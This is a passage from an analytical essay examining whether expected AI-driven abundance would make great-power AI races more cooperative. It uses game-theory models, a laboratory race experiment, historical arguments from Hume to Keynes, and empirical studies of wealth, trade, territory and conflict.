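The argument is weaker, but still holds, if the total grows less. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a grab breaks even at a 65 per cent chance of success when the total grows threefold, compared with 80 per cent at tenfold and 92 per cent at a thousandfold. A party with an even chance of success would accept as little as 21 per cent of a tenfold total or 39 per cent of a threefold one. Two such parties could still reach a deal when the total grows threefold, but they would have less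 room to disagree about what is fair.

The threefold case is also weaker because ordinary growth of 3.5 per cent a year would produce the same gain in 32 years anyway. A party that loses a race, but not a war, might reasonably expect to receive much of that growth, so it would have less to fear from failure. Tenfold growth within twenty or thirty years is a better basis for the argument. That would require about 8 to 12 per cent growth a year, which is faster than any large rich economy has sustained but far less than a thousandfold rise would need.

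The dangers of AI may also arrive before the wealth. The working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use AI to hack the financial system long before AI has automated enough tasks to transform the economy. Governments may therefore have to decide whether to trust one another when the threats are already visible but their economies are still growing at only 3 per cent.

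## Does a larger prize calm a race or intensify it?

A larger prize calms a race if the loser can also expect a good part of it, and intensifies the race if the winner takes everything. So the Paretotopian argument that abundance will make rivals more cautious can be right, even though people usually compete harder when there is more to win. How dangerous the race is for everyone also matters, and writers on AI races often conflate this with how the prize is divided.

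### Drexler's payoff matrix

In his 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler scores the outcomes of a choice facing two great powers. Each can try to dominate or cooperate, which for Drexler means aiming for a world where defence beats attack. If both cooperate, each scores 95. If only one tries to dominate, it scores 100 and the other scores −100. If both try to dominate, Drexler scores each "±100?".

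Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. Taken literally, his numbers imply the opposite, because they create a prisoners' dilemma in which trying to dominate is better whatever the rival does. If its rival cooperates, a state gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by trying to dominate. If its rival tries to dominate, the state gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by trying to dominate too, assuming the uncertain ±100 averages out at zero. The temptation may be larger than five points because, as Drexler admits in a footnote, the small gap counts only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

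The argument holds again once a bid for dominance can fail. If a bid against a cooperating rival succeeds with probability *p*, and the two sides swap scores when it fails, the bid is worth 200*p* − 100. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation if *p* is below 97.5 per cent. If cooperation scored only 50, *p* would have to be below 75 per cent. When *p* is between those two figures, abundance turns a prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game.

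Each state must still worry that its rival will make a bid first. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 95*q* + (1 − *q*)(100 − 200*p*) and a bid is worth *q*(200*p* − 100). Cooperation comes out ahead when *q* is greater than (200*p* − 100)/95. Here is how much trust that requires:

| Chance that a bid succeeds | Trust needed if cooperation pays 95 | Trust needed if cooperation pays 50 |
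|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | No amount is enough |
| 75% | 53% | 100% |
| 60% | 21% | 40% |
| 50% | None | None |

Once cooperation is nearly as good as victory, further abundance does little to reduce the trust required. In the top row, raising the reward for cooperation from 95 to 100 lowers the required trust from 84 per cent to 80, while cutting a bid's chance of success from 90 per cent to 75 lowers it from 84 per cent to 53. So abundance can change the type of game, but the trust needed in the new game depends mainly on how likely a bid is to succeed.

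These figures generously assume that the intended victim becomes dominant if a bid fails. If the victim merely survives with a score of zero, the trust needed is 86 per cent when a bid has a 90 per cent chance of success, and still 34 per cent when the chance is 50 per cent.

Drexler blames the present race largely on a lack of imagination. He argues that governments assume nobody can build a stable defence, so they don't see cooperation as an option, and because no state will accept subordination, they race. If he is right about the technology, better analysis would help a lot. But a government could accept everything he says about defence and still think its rival only 60 per cent likely to cooperate.

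### When the winner takes everything

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is a standard model of contests in which nobody shares the prize. Two rivals spend effort, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth *V*, a rival that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* has an expected net gain of *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. Spending one more unit raises the expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so a rival gains by spending more until this falls to one. For equal rivals, that happens when each has spent *V*/4, so together they spend half the value of the prize.

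Rivals therefore put a thousand times as much effort into winning a prize that is a thousand times larger. If two rivals fight over 1,000 units, each spends 250 and can expect to come out 250 ahead. If they first agree to split 900 units equally and fight over only the last 100, each spends 25 and can expect to come out 475 ahead. They would have to agree to share 99.9 per cent of the prize in advance to reduce their spending to what it would be in a fight over one unit.

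That calculation assumes linear utility and rivals who can spend as much as they like. Suppose instead that each has 0.5 units and logarithmic utility, and that the loser keeps whatever it didn't spend. Each would then spend about 36 per cent of its holdings for a prize of one unit and about 82 per cent for a prize of 1,000. Diminishing marginal utility keeps the effort from growing a thousandfold, but the rivals still fight harder over the larger prize. Both would much rather split it, but neither has a way within the contest to make the other stop.

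Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models competing companies. Above a critical market size, the companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how people behave when only the winner collects. Online participants played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players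 who tied got 50 each.

Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but a player who made them risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for a player who had chosen Unsafe only some of the time.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support the researchers' two advance predictions, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices.

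The rules of the game suggest why a 90 per cent risk put so few people off. In a nine-round race against somebody who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. On average that earns about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. If the winner had received 55 units and the loser 45, the single Unsafe choice would also have been worth about 59, and the temptation would have vanished. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic. The researchers did not try a shared prize.)

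Other results came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. This fits an assurance game, where people do what they expect the other side to do, but it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Among players in pairs that had both just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

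The experiment is a poor test of the Paretotopian argument because the size of the prize never changed, nobody could offer to share it, and unsafe players endangered only themselves. But it does show that a severe maximum penalty may deter few people if they can win by taking only a small part of the risk.

### How much better off is the winner?

In most formal models of AI races, the gap between winning and losing matters. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models development teams that differ in capability and choose how much safety to give up for speed. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". If there is a disaster, every team scores 0.

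Suppose two teams don't know how capable either of them is, and capability matters as much to winning as cutting corners does. The model gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster when *e* is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster. The chance falls to 33 per cent when *e* is 0.75 and to zero when it is 0.5. More competitors raise the risk, and with five teams the chance is 60 per cent when *e* is 0.5. Knowing exactly how close the rival is can also raise the risk, because a narrow lead gives a team reason to cut corners. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance is 42 per cent when *e* is 0.5.

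Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity (*e*) by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. But *e* measures only how much worse losing is than winning, so giving the loser a large share would lower it even between states that detest each other.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When it is smaller, the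 game has two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both accelerate. A country should then be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 20, a country needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will be careful before it is better off being careful itself. If both prizes are ten times larger, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, and each country is better off racing however much it trusts the other. But if the first country gets 1,000 and the second gets 950, each needs to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival will be careful.

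This assumes that *c*, the loss from the danger, stays at 20 while the prizes grow. If a disaster would also destroy the new wealth, *c* might grow tenfold as well, and the trust needed would stay at 80 per cent.

The RAND researchers also model a repeated game in which the countries choose their pace each round until one builds AGI. If first place is tempting enough to outweigh the danger, cooperation requires careful development to bring larger benefits than racing before AGI arrives. Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain as AGI looks more likely to arrive in the next round. A sudden expansion would help governments see the gains as one large decision, but in this model they are most tempted to defect as AGI approaches.

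*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both, an estimate based on surveys of AI experts. Without a catastrophe, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both score −*C*, where *C* is its cost.

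The model has four possible results:

- Safe Harmony, where both states pause whatever the other does.
- Trust, which is an assurance game.
- Preemption, where a race is the only stable outcome.
- Subversion, where the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

Under the paper's formulas, with its lower setting for uncertainty, a joint pause between two equal states in a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. When *W* falls to 0.7, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

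Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, affecting the second more. Roussel and colleagues describe this setting as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so the setting measures how little a head start or extra haste affects who wins.

The researchers measure *C* relative to the prize, so a larger prize makes the same catastrophe count for less. The next table uses illustrative figures, calculated from the paper's formulas, to show what this could mean for Drexler's argument. It assumes two equal states with 0.5 units each, logarithmic utility, and a catastrophe that leaves each with 1 per cent of today's holdings.

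| Growth in the total | What a safe loser gets | *W* | *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | What it has today | 1 | 6.6 | Trust |
| 1,000 times | What it has today | 1 | 0.61 | Preemption |
| 1,000 times | 1% of the total | 0.61 | 0.61 | Trust |
| 1,000 times | 10% of the total | 0.29 | 0.61 | Trust |
| 1,000 times | 25% of the total | 0.15 | 0.63 | Safe Harmony |

If the winner keeps all the growth, a thousandfold expansion rules out a cooperative outcome that was possible when the total grew by only half. Giving the loser 1 per cent of the enlarged total, twenty times what it has today, is just enough to restore that outcome. At 25 per cent, each state would pause even if it expected the other to race. Both results depend on the loser believing that it will get its share.

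The result also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it left the states with nothing, logarithmic utility would make *C* infinite, and both states would pause no matter how large the prize was.

### Shared benefit and shared danger

Rivals might cooperate to share something valuable or to avoid a disaster they would all suffer. Drexler's high score for mutual cooperation depends on the shared gains, although *Coercive Cooperation* also cites the risks of an arms race. Much of the recent work on AI races relies mainly on the threat of a shared disaster.

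In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that would motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is also extremely dangerous. A rival might bomb the data centres before the project was finished. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat every army, and even a system that stayed under control could let a few people overpower their own democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

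In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it defects against a cooperator, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. A state should therefore cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. That threshold is very low, but it depends on the assumption that victory is worth only a fifth as much as mutual cooperation.

In a second, less comforting example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. A state that recognises the shared danger will hold back only if it also expects its rival to hold back.

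The effect of a larger prize also depends on what the parties receive if they cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, assumes that cooperation means nobody builds superintelligence, and gives that outcome a value of zero. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom passes 10 per cent. If winning were worth ten times as much, that threshold would rise to 53 per cent. Under these assumptions, a larger prize makes agreement harder because the parties would have to give it up.

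Under Drexler's proposal the cooperators get the abundance, so shared benefit and shared danger reinforce each other. In his original matrix, a bid for dominance always succeeds. Suppose any bid instead carried some chance of ruining both sides, at −100 each. With cooperation worth 95, a 2.5 per cent chance of ruin would be enough to make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. With cooperation worth only 50, the chance would have to be 25 per cent. At the 15 per cent used by Roussel and colleagues, the game is an assurance game if cooperation is worth 95 and a prisoners' dilemma if it is worth 50.

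The danger has this effect only if one side's bid is enough to cause it. If disaster happens only when both sides race, a state that expects its rival to hold back is as tempted to race as before.

Root (2026) likewise suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation. But this would require governments to believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but they don't show how a government would weigh the risk of catastrophe against military supremacy. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China have been accelerating investment despite acknowledging the potential for global catastrophe.

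Shared danger could also disappear if engineers learned to build powerful AI both quickly and safely. In the RAND model, *c* would then fall to zero, and any advantage for the first country would make the game a prisoners' dilemma again. An agreement based only on fear might therefore fail just when the wealth became available, but a large share for the second country would still reduce the temptation to race.

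### The cost of waiting

If cooperation means going slower, a larger prize also makes it more expensive. Suppose a leader expects to live another 40 years and cares only about that time. Building advanced AI now carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would leave everyone with 1 per cent of what they have today. Waiting five years would make it safer. With logarithmic utility and a threefold gain, the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 14.4 per cent. With a thousandfold gain, it must cut the risk to about 8.6 per cent, because each year of waiting gives up so much more. (A leader who also cared about future generations would accept a longer wait for the same improvement in safety.)

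In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is less likely to come first, but the model doesn't count the loss from receiving the benefits later. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this loss could be personal for somebody in power today, since fast development could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The post's writer replies that government leaders mostly don't take this into account yet, though heads of AI companies might.

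Drexler's plan in *Coercive Cooperation* would avoid some of the delay because it would redirect development rather than stop it. The companies and agencies building weapons would turn to defensive systems and ways of checking compliance. Drexler expects mistrust and military institutions built around winning to make the change hard to start. But he argues that earlier spending on the race would not be wasted, because both kinds of work use much of the same technology. That overlap would also make it easier for a state to go back to building weapons.

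## Who argued before that plenty would end conflict?

Writers made versions of Drexler's argument long before he did, but on different grounds. Some thought plenty would remove the reason for conflict, because people don't fight over what everyone already has. Others thought it would deter people from fighting, because richer people have more to lose. Still others expected plenty to change what people want, so that they would care less about money or power.

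These claims are easy to confuse. For example, a rich trading state might leave its neighbour's ports alone only because a war would ruin its banks. The ports are still worth having and the state still wants them, so the peace depends entirely on the cost of war.

### Nothing left to fight over

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the purest version of the claim that plenty removes the reason for conflict. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines that nature gives everyone whatever they could want, without any work. Rules of property would then be pointless, because someone whose coat was taken could pick up another just as good. Hume says people already treat air as nobody's property, and land too in large countries with few inhabitants.

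The sea was a harder case because states claimed to own parts of it even though ships don't use it up. Hume's explanation is that the profits of navigation are limited. Rivals might likewise fight over the advantage a piece of software gives, even if they can all copy it.

Hume imagined unlimited goods to show that rules of property exist only because they are useful, not to predict a paradise. He thought real life lay between extreme plenty and extreme want. A world a thousand times richer would still lie between them. Drexler's parties would have to agree on shares and respect them, so they would need the rules that Hume's unlimited goods make unnecessary.

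Two of Hume's other remarks are closer to Drexler's argument. He writes that unequal division takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich, an early version of the premise that extra resources matter less the more one already has. He also imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to make us feel their resentment. He says we should treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. A state that fell far enough behind in AI would be in a similar position, because its rival would have no opposition to fear.

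In *The German Ideology* (written in 1845 and 1846), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued that a revolution could not end conflict between classes until industry had become far more productive. Otherwise "want is merely made general", and people go back to fighting over necessities. Even with plenty, workers would still have to abolish private property, and do so in the leading countries at the same time, because expanding trade would destroy communism confined to one place. Marx and Engels also wrote that satisfying one need creates new ones, which makes it hard to say when there would be enough.

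Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who popularised the geodesic dome, extended the claim to war between nations. He lost his job in 1927 and spent a year studying social problems, according to the scholarly article *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*. He disagreed with followers of Thomas Malthus, who were then arguing that population would always outgrow the food supply. Fuller thought engineers could keep doing more with less until there was enough for everybody. Scott Carrier, in *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller*, quotes his later conclusion that everyone on Earth could live better than anyone ever had. Fuller said "It no longer has to be you or me", and concluded that selfishness was unnecessary and war obsolete.

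In a passage on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Livingry* page, Fuller blames religion and politics for assuming that there can never be enough. He wanted people to hear that there could be enough before somebody pushed "the button that triggers the pushing of all the buttons", so he relied on shared danger as well as shared plenty.

Food offers a partial test of Fuller's view. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's supply at nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person a day, more than most people need. Engineers and farmers have so far kept food production ahead of population growth, contrary to Malthus's prediction, but wars continue and cause much of the worst hunger.

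The historian David Potter (1954) was more interested in peace within a country. In *People of Plenty*, he argued that economic abundance had shaped the American character. In Europe, helping the poor had usually meant taking from the rich. The United States could offer poor people a chance to rise while the rich kept what they had, so class conflict was milder. This is close to Drexler's picture of growth that makes everyone better off. But Potter also thought that people who are always free to rise can never feel sure of their place.

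American plenty had not been peaceful for everyone, though. Settlers took much of the land from Native Americans by force. Abundant land also led the North and South to quarrel over whether slavery should spread into the new territories, and that dispute helped cause the Civil War.

In a modern version of Potter's claim, The Argument's *How scarcity politics eats liberalism* argues that shortages of important resources lead people to see politics as zero-sum and make them hostile to outsiders. If so, growth might calm politics even before everyone has enough, but only if people notice the growth.

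### Too much to lose

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French political philosopher Montesquieu wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. He expected growing trade to reduce war between trading nations, because when one country needs to buy and the other needs to sell, each depends on the other and would suffer from a war. He also thought trade made people less ferocious by teaching them about foreign customs, so he expected it to change people as well as their incentives.

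Historians call this the *doux commerce* (gentle commerce) thesis. Montesquieu limited it to nations. He thought commerce did not unite individuals, and that in countries where people cared only about trade, they would charge for the smallest kindness. Essential Scholars' *Montesquieu on Commerce* (2023) adds that commerce created opportunities for injustice through imperialism and colonialism. Two trading powers could be at peace with each other while taking resources from people too weak to resist.

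Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, scorned the idea. In *Federalist* No. 6 (1787), he asked whether commerce had done anything more than change the objects of war. Carthage, Venice, Holland and Britain had all been great trading powers and had fought often. Hamilton thought the love of wealth could drive people to war as readily as the love of glory.

The English journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1909) that conquest could not make a modern nation richer, even after an easy victory, because modern wealth rested on credit and contracts that crossed borders. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting collapse would also ruin German firms that depended on English credit. If the Germans left private property alone, the inhabitants would keep their wealth and Germany would gain nothing. Angell pointed out that when Germany annexed Alsace, no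 individual German acquired any Alsatian property.

He also compared government bond prices. Belgian bonds paying 3 per cent sold at 96, while German bonds paying the same rate sold at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from Belgium but demanded about 3.7 per cent from Germany. If military power made a country's wealth safer, investors should have accepted the lower return from Germany.

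Angell wrote in his preface that war is futile, not impossible. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* also corrects the common claim that he thought war had become impossible and that 1914 proved him wrong. He thought governments would keep preparing for war until public opinion changed. Each country armed because it assumed that others could gain by attacking, so persuading people that conquest brought no gain would also reduce the need for defence. That could work only if each country could tell that its neighbours had been persuaded too.

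The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan replied in 1912 that Angell had misunderstood why nations fight. He argued that they also go to war out of ambition, self-respect and anger at injustice, and that proving war loses money does not remove those motives. Later evidence has also weakened Angell's economics. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that Nazi Germany extracted large revenues from the industrial economies it occupied in western Europe. A ruthless conqueror could make people keep working and take much of what they produced.

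### Plenty and human wants

In 1930, at the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. The struggle for subsistence would be over, and three hours of work a day would be enough to keep most people content. Society would no longer need to admire people for accumulating money, and would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity".

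Keynes assumed peace in his essay, though writers sometimes treat it as a promise that wealth brings peace. He expected plenty only if there were "no important wars", and he listed the avoidance of war among the things that would decide how quickly plenty arrived. He did expect one kind of conflict to fade, the everyday struggle for a living.

Keynes also divided needs into two kinds. People feel some needs regardless of what their neighbours have, and those can be satisfied. Others come from the wish to feel superior, and he admitted that these might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

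Other writers had already given that problem much more weight. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) that conveniences soon turn into needs, so that people are more unhappy to lose them than they ever were happy to have them. In a note to the *Discourse*, he imagines a man in society who first wants necessities, then luxuries, then immense wealth, then subjects and slaves. The man's passions grow stronger as his needs become less urgent, and he ends up cutting throats until he is sole master of the universe.

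The American economist Thorstein Veblen came to a similar conclusion in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He thought that people seek wealth largely to outdo one another, so no general increase in a community's wealth could satisfy them, however fairly it was divided. If so, plenty cannot remove the reason for conflict, because people cannot all outdo one another.

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971), in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, thought that competition of this kind was a product of history and could end. He argued that scarcity had provided the justification for private property, class rule, the patriarchal family and the state, and that this justification was gone now that machines could produce enough for everyone. But he did not expect habits of domination to disappear by themselves. He criticised socialists for keeping hierarchy under new names, and said that calling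 a society "post-scarcity" just because it had a lot of goods was like calling a living organism a large quantity of chemicals.

Bookchin also gave a reason to expect conflict to rise before it fell. He argued that people put up with poverty when they think it is unavoidable, but find it intolerable once they can see that there could be enough for all. Their expectations then keep rising. Bookchin welcomed this because he wanted a revolution, but it weakens the hope that the prospect of abundance alone will keep people calm, especially if the first gains go to a few.

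### What became of Keynes's predictions

Keynes was right about income. Estimates from the Maddison Project, which reconstructs national incomes over long periods, imply that by 2018 income per person was more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and more than five times in the United States. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important growth in population, but incomes rose this much despite the Second World War and a roughly fourfold increase in the world's population.

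His forecast of working hours was much less accurate. American workers averaged about 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and about 1,750 in 2017. The fifteen-hour week he predicted would come to 780 hours a year, even without holidays. Project Syndicate's 2012 commentary *Labor's Paradise Lost* says that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Average incomes therefore exaggerate how far the typical worker could afford to cut back.

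Inequality probably isn't the whole explanation, since many well-paid people also work long hours. In Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays about the forecast, the economist Robert Frank argues that Keynes underestimated how much people's standards depend on what those around them have. A house that seemed comfortable in 1930 may seem cramped when all the neighbours have bigger ones.

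People in rich countries haven't come to regard the love of money as an illness. The record is evidence against the claim that plenty changes what people want, at least when incomes rise only four- or fivefold over several generations. It fits Drexler's premise better, since that premise doesn't require people to stop wanting more. Americans took some of their gains as free time, which fits the idea that extra income becomes less valuable.

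### What is new in Drexler's version

Drexler wrote about plenty long before he wrote about AI. *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes molecular machines, which he called assemblers, that could build almost anything from cheap materials, including copies of themselves. He worried that states could use them to build weapons very quickly, and that rulers might have no use for their subjects once they no longer needed their labour. To prevent disaster, he mainly proposed that cooperating democracies stay ahead in the technology and build defensive systems, and he treated abundance as something to enjoy if the world survived.

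*Radical Abundance* (2013) focused more on motives. Drexler argued that cheap, atomically precise manufacturing should make governments rethink their national interests, because many of the scarce resources they compete for would matter less. His argument is still mostly that plenty removes the reason for conflict, although he also recognised that the technology could start an arms race.

The Paretotopian argument differs from these earlier ones because the incentive comes from expecting plenty. Hume thought rules of property would become useless only once goods were unlimited, and Keynes expected morals to change as wealth accumulated "gradually, not as a catastrophe". Drexler wants governments to change their behaviour before the wealth arrives, because they expect it to come in one big jump.

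Drexler's argument is closest to Angell's but makes a weaker assumption. Angell had to show that even a successful conquest was worthless, while Drexler can accept that victory would bring gains, as long as they would be only a little larger than a fair share and the attempt might fail. Liberman's evidence on Nazi Germany therefore weakens Angell's argument more than Drexler's.

Drexler's version also doesn't require people to become less selfish, and their greed is part of what makes the shared gains attractive. Bookchin, by contrast, needed people to give up domination, and Montesquieu hoped trade would make them gentler. Rousseau and Veblen would still expect people to want more once they were rich.

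## Have richer and faster-growing states fought less?

Researchers have used records of past conflicts to test parts of the claim that plenty brings peace. Most have studied whether rich states fight less than poor ones, and others have studied states that grow quickly or trade heavily. Drexler's claim is about how governments behave when they expect to become much richer, which hardly anyone has studied directly.

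Full wars between states are rare, so most of these studies count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A dispute can be as minor as a warning shot at a fishing boat, so findings about disputes may not hold for the large wars that matter most to Drexler's argument.

### Do rich states fight less?

The best-known study is *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) by the political scientist Erik Gartzke. He compared pairs of states year by year during the Cold War and found that economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests were all associated with fewer disputes. Once he accounted for these factors, democracy no longer had a clear effect. But development made disputes less likely mainly between neighbours. Richer states were more prone to disputes with distant countries, probably because they could afford to send forces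 there.

In 2005, Gartzke reported that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy at reducing conflict. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because democracy's effect in that comparison was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced Gartzke's result on democracy to three problems. Gartzke's sample left out some observations involving communist countries, as well as those from before 1966. He also controlled for region and made a mistake in accounting for time, which matters because states that fought recently are more likely to fight again. Dafoe concluded that the peace among democracies remains one of the most robust patterns in international relations.

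A later statistical check, *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tested whether economic factors could explain that pattern away. Financial openness met the minimum conditions for doing so only in the 1980s, and only with Gartzke's own measure of democracy. There are no data on financial openness for the 1950s. The political scientist Michael Mousseau has long defended another rival explanation, that economies built on contracts with strangers make states peaceful. *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, by Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, reanalysed a version that used spending on life insurance to measure such contracts, and again found that democracy still mattered.

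This dispute matters for Drexler's argument, which has to work for autocracies too. If rich states have been peaceful mainly because most of them were democracies, making China or Russia richer would not have the same effect.

American protection is another possible explanation. *Commercial Peace Update* (2005), a post on the Duck of Minerva blog, points out that nearly every important open economy in Gartzke's 2005 data belonged to the US security system. It quotes a reader who noted that Greece and Turkey came close to war several times and backed off because they feared the United States, not the financial markets.

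Conflict may not rise or fall steadily with income. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, found that states at a middle level of development were the most likely to get into militarised conflicts. Very poor states rarely have the means to pursue territorial claims, while rich ones have less reason to because they depend more on services and trade. States in the middle have both the means and the motive. A state whose economy grew quickly enough might pass through this stage in a few years, but it could do a lot of damage in that time.

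### Land and oil

The evidence favours Drexler more when researchers look at what states fight about. In *To conquer or compel*, Gartzke and Rohner (2010) argue that economic development makes states better able to project force but less willing to use it for some purposes. High-income states fight less often to conquer territory or other tangible assets, but more often to make others follow their preferred policies and to police places that nobody owns, such as the high seas. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern better than a war of annexation would.

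A shift away from fighting over land would be valuable in itself. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* (Vasquez and Henehan, 2001) found that disputes over territory were generally more likely to lead to war than disputes over policies or regimes.

*Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on where wealth comes from. It compares how far states relied on income from land over 200 years with how much they competed militarily for territory. In 160 regression models, reliance on land predicted more competition. This held in autocracies as well as democracies, which supports Drexler's argument. *A Modern Peace?* (2016) uses World Bank data on the make-up of economies to argue, similarly, that industrialised states can gain more by investing at home than by conquest.

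AI could strengthen that effect if most of the new wealth came from software and automated factories, which a state can build at home. But if growth came to depend on energy, minerals and sites for solar farms, territory could become valuable again.

Oil provides a more precise test because its location is known. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) studied 606 pairs of neighbouring states from 1946 to 2008, including some separated by up to 400 miles of sea. It counted a pair as hostile in any year when the two states fought a war or used lesser force against each other, such as a blockade or a raid. Its estimates allow for how prone each country is to conflict in general, and for income, military strength, democracy, trade and alliances.

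| Where the oil is | Chance of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has it, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have it, one at the border and one very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have it, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

When only one country has oil and it is very far from the border, the risk of conflict is about the same as when neither has oil. Two states with oil at equal distances from the border are only slightly more likely to clash than two states with none. Caselli and colleagues also found very little evidence that the total amount of oil a country owns makes conflict more likely. This suggests that who could seize a resource matters more than how much of it exists. The findings therefore support Drexler's emphasis on an acceptable division, but not the idea that a larger total reduces conflict by itself.

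The results are weaker than they look in the table. When Caselli and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between pairs of countries, most of the effects lost statistical significance, because too few pairs had discovered oil or changed their borders during the period. They also model states' utility as linear in oil, which leaves out the diminishing returns that Drexler relies on.

For AI, Taiwan is already something like an oil field near a border. It makes most of the world's most advanced chips and lies roughly 100 miles from mainland China. But its factories need foreign equipment and highly skilled staff, so an invader might capture very little of use.

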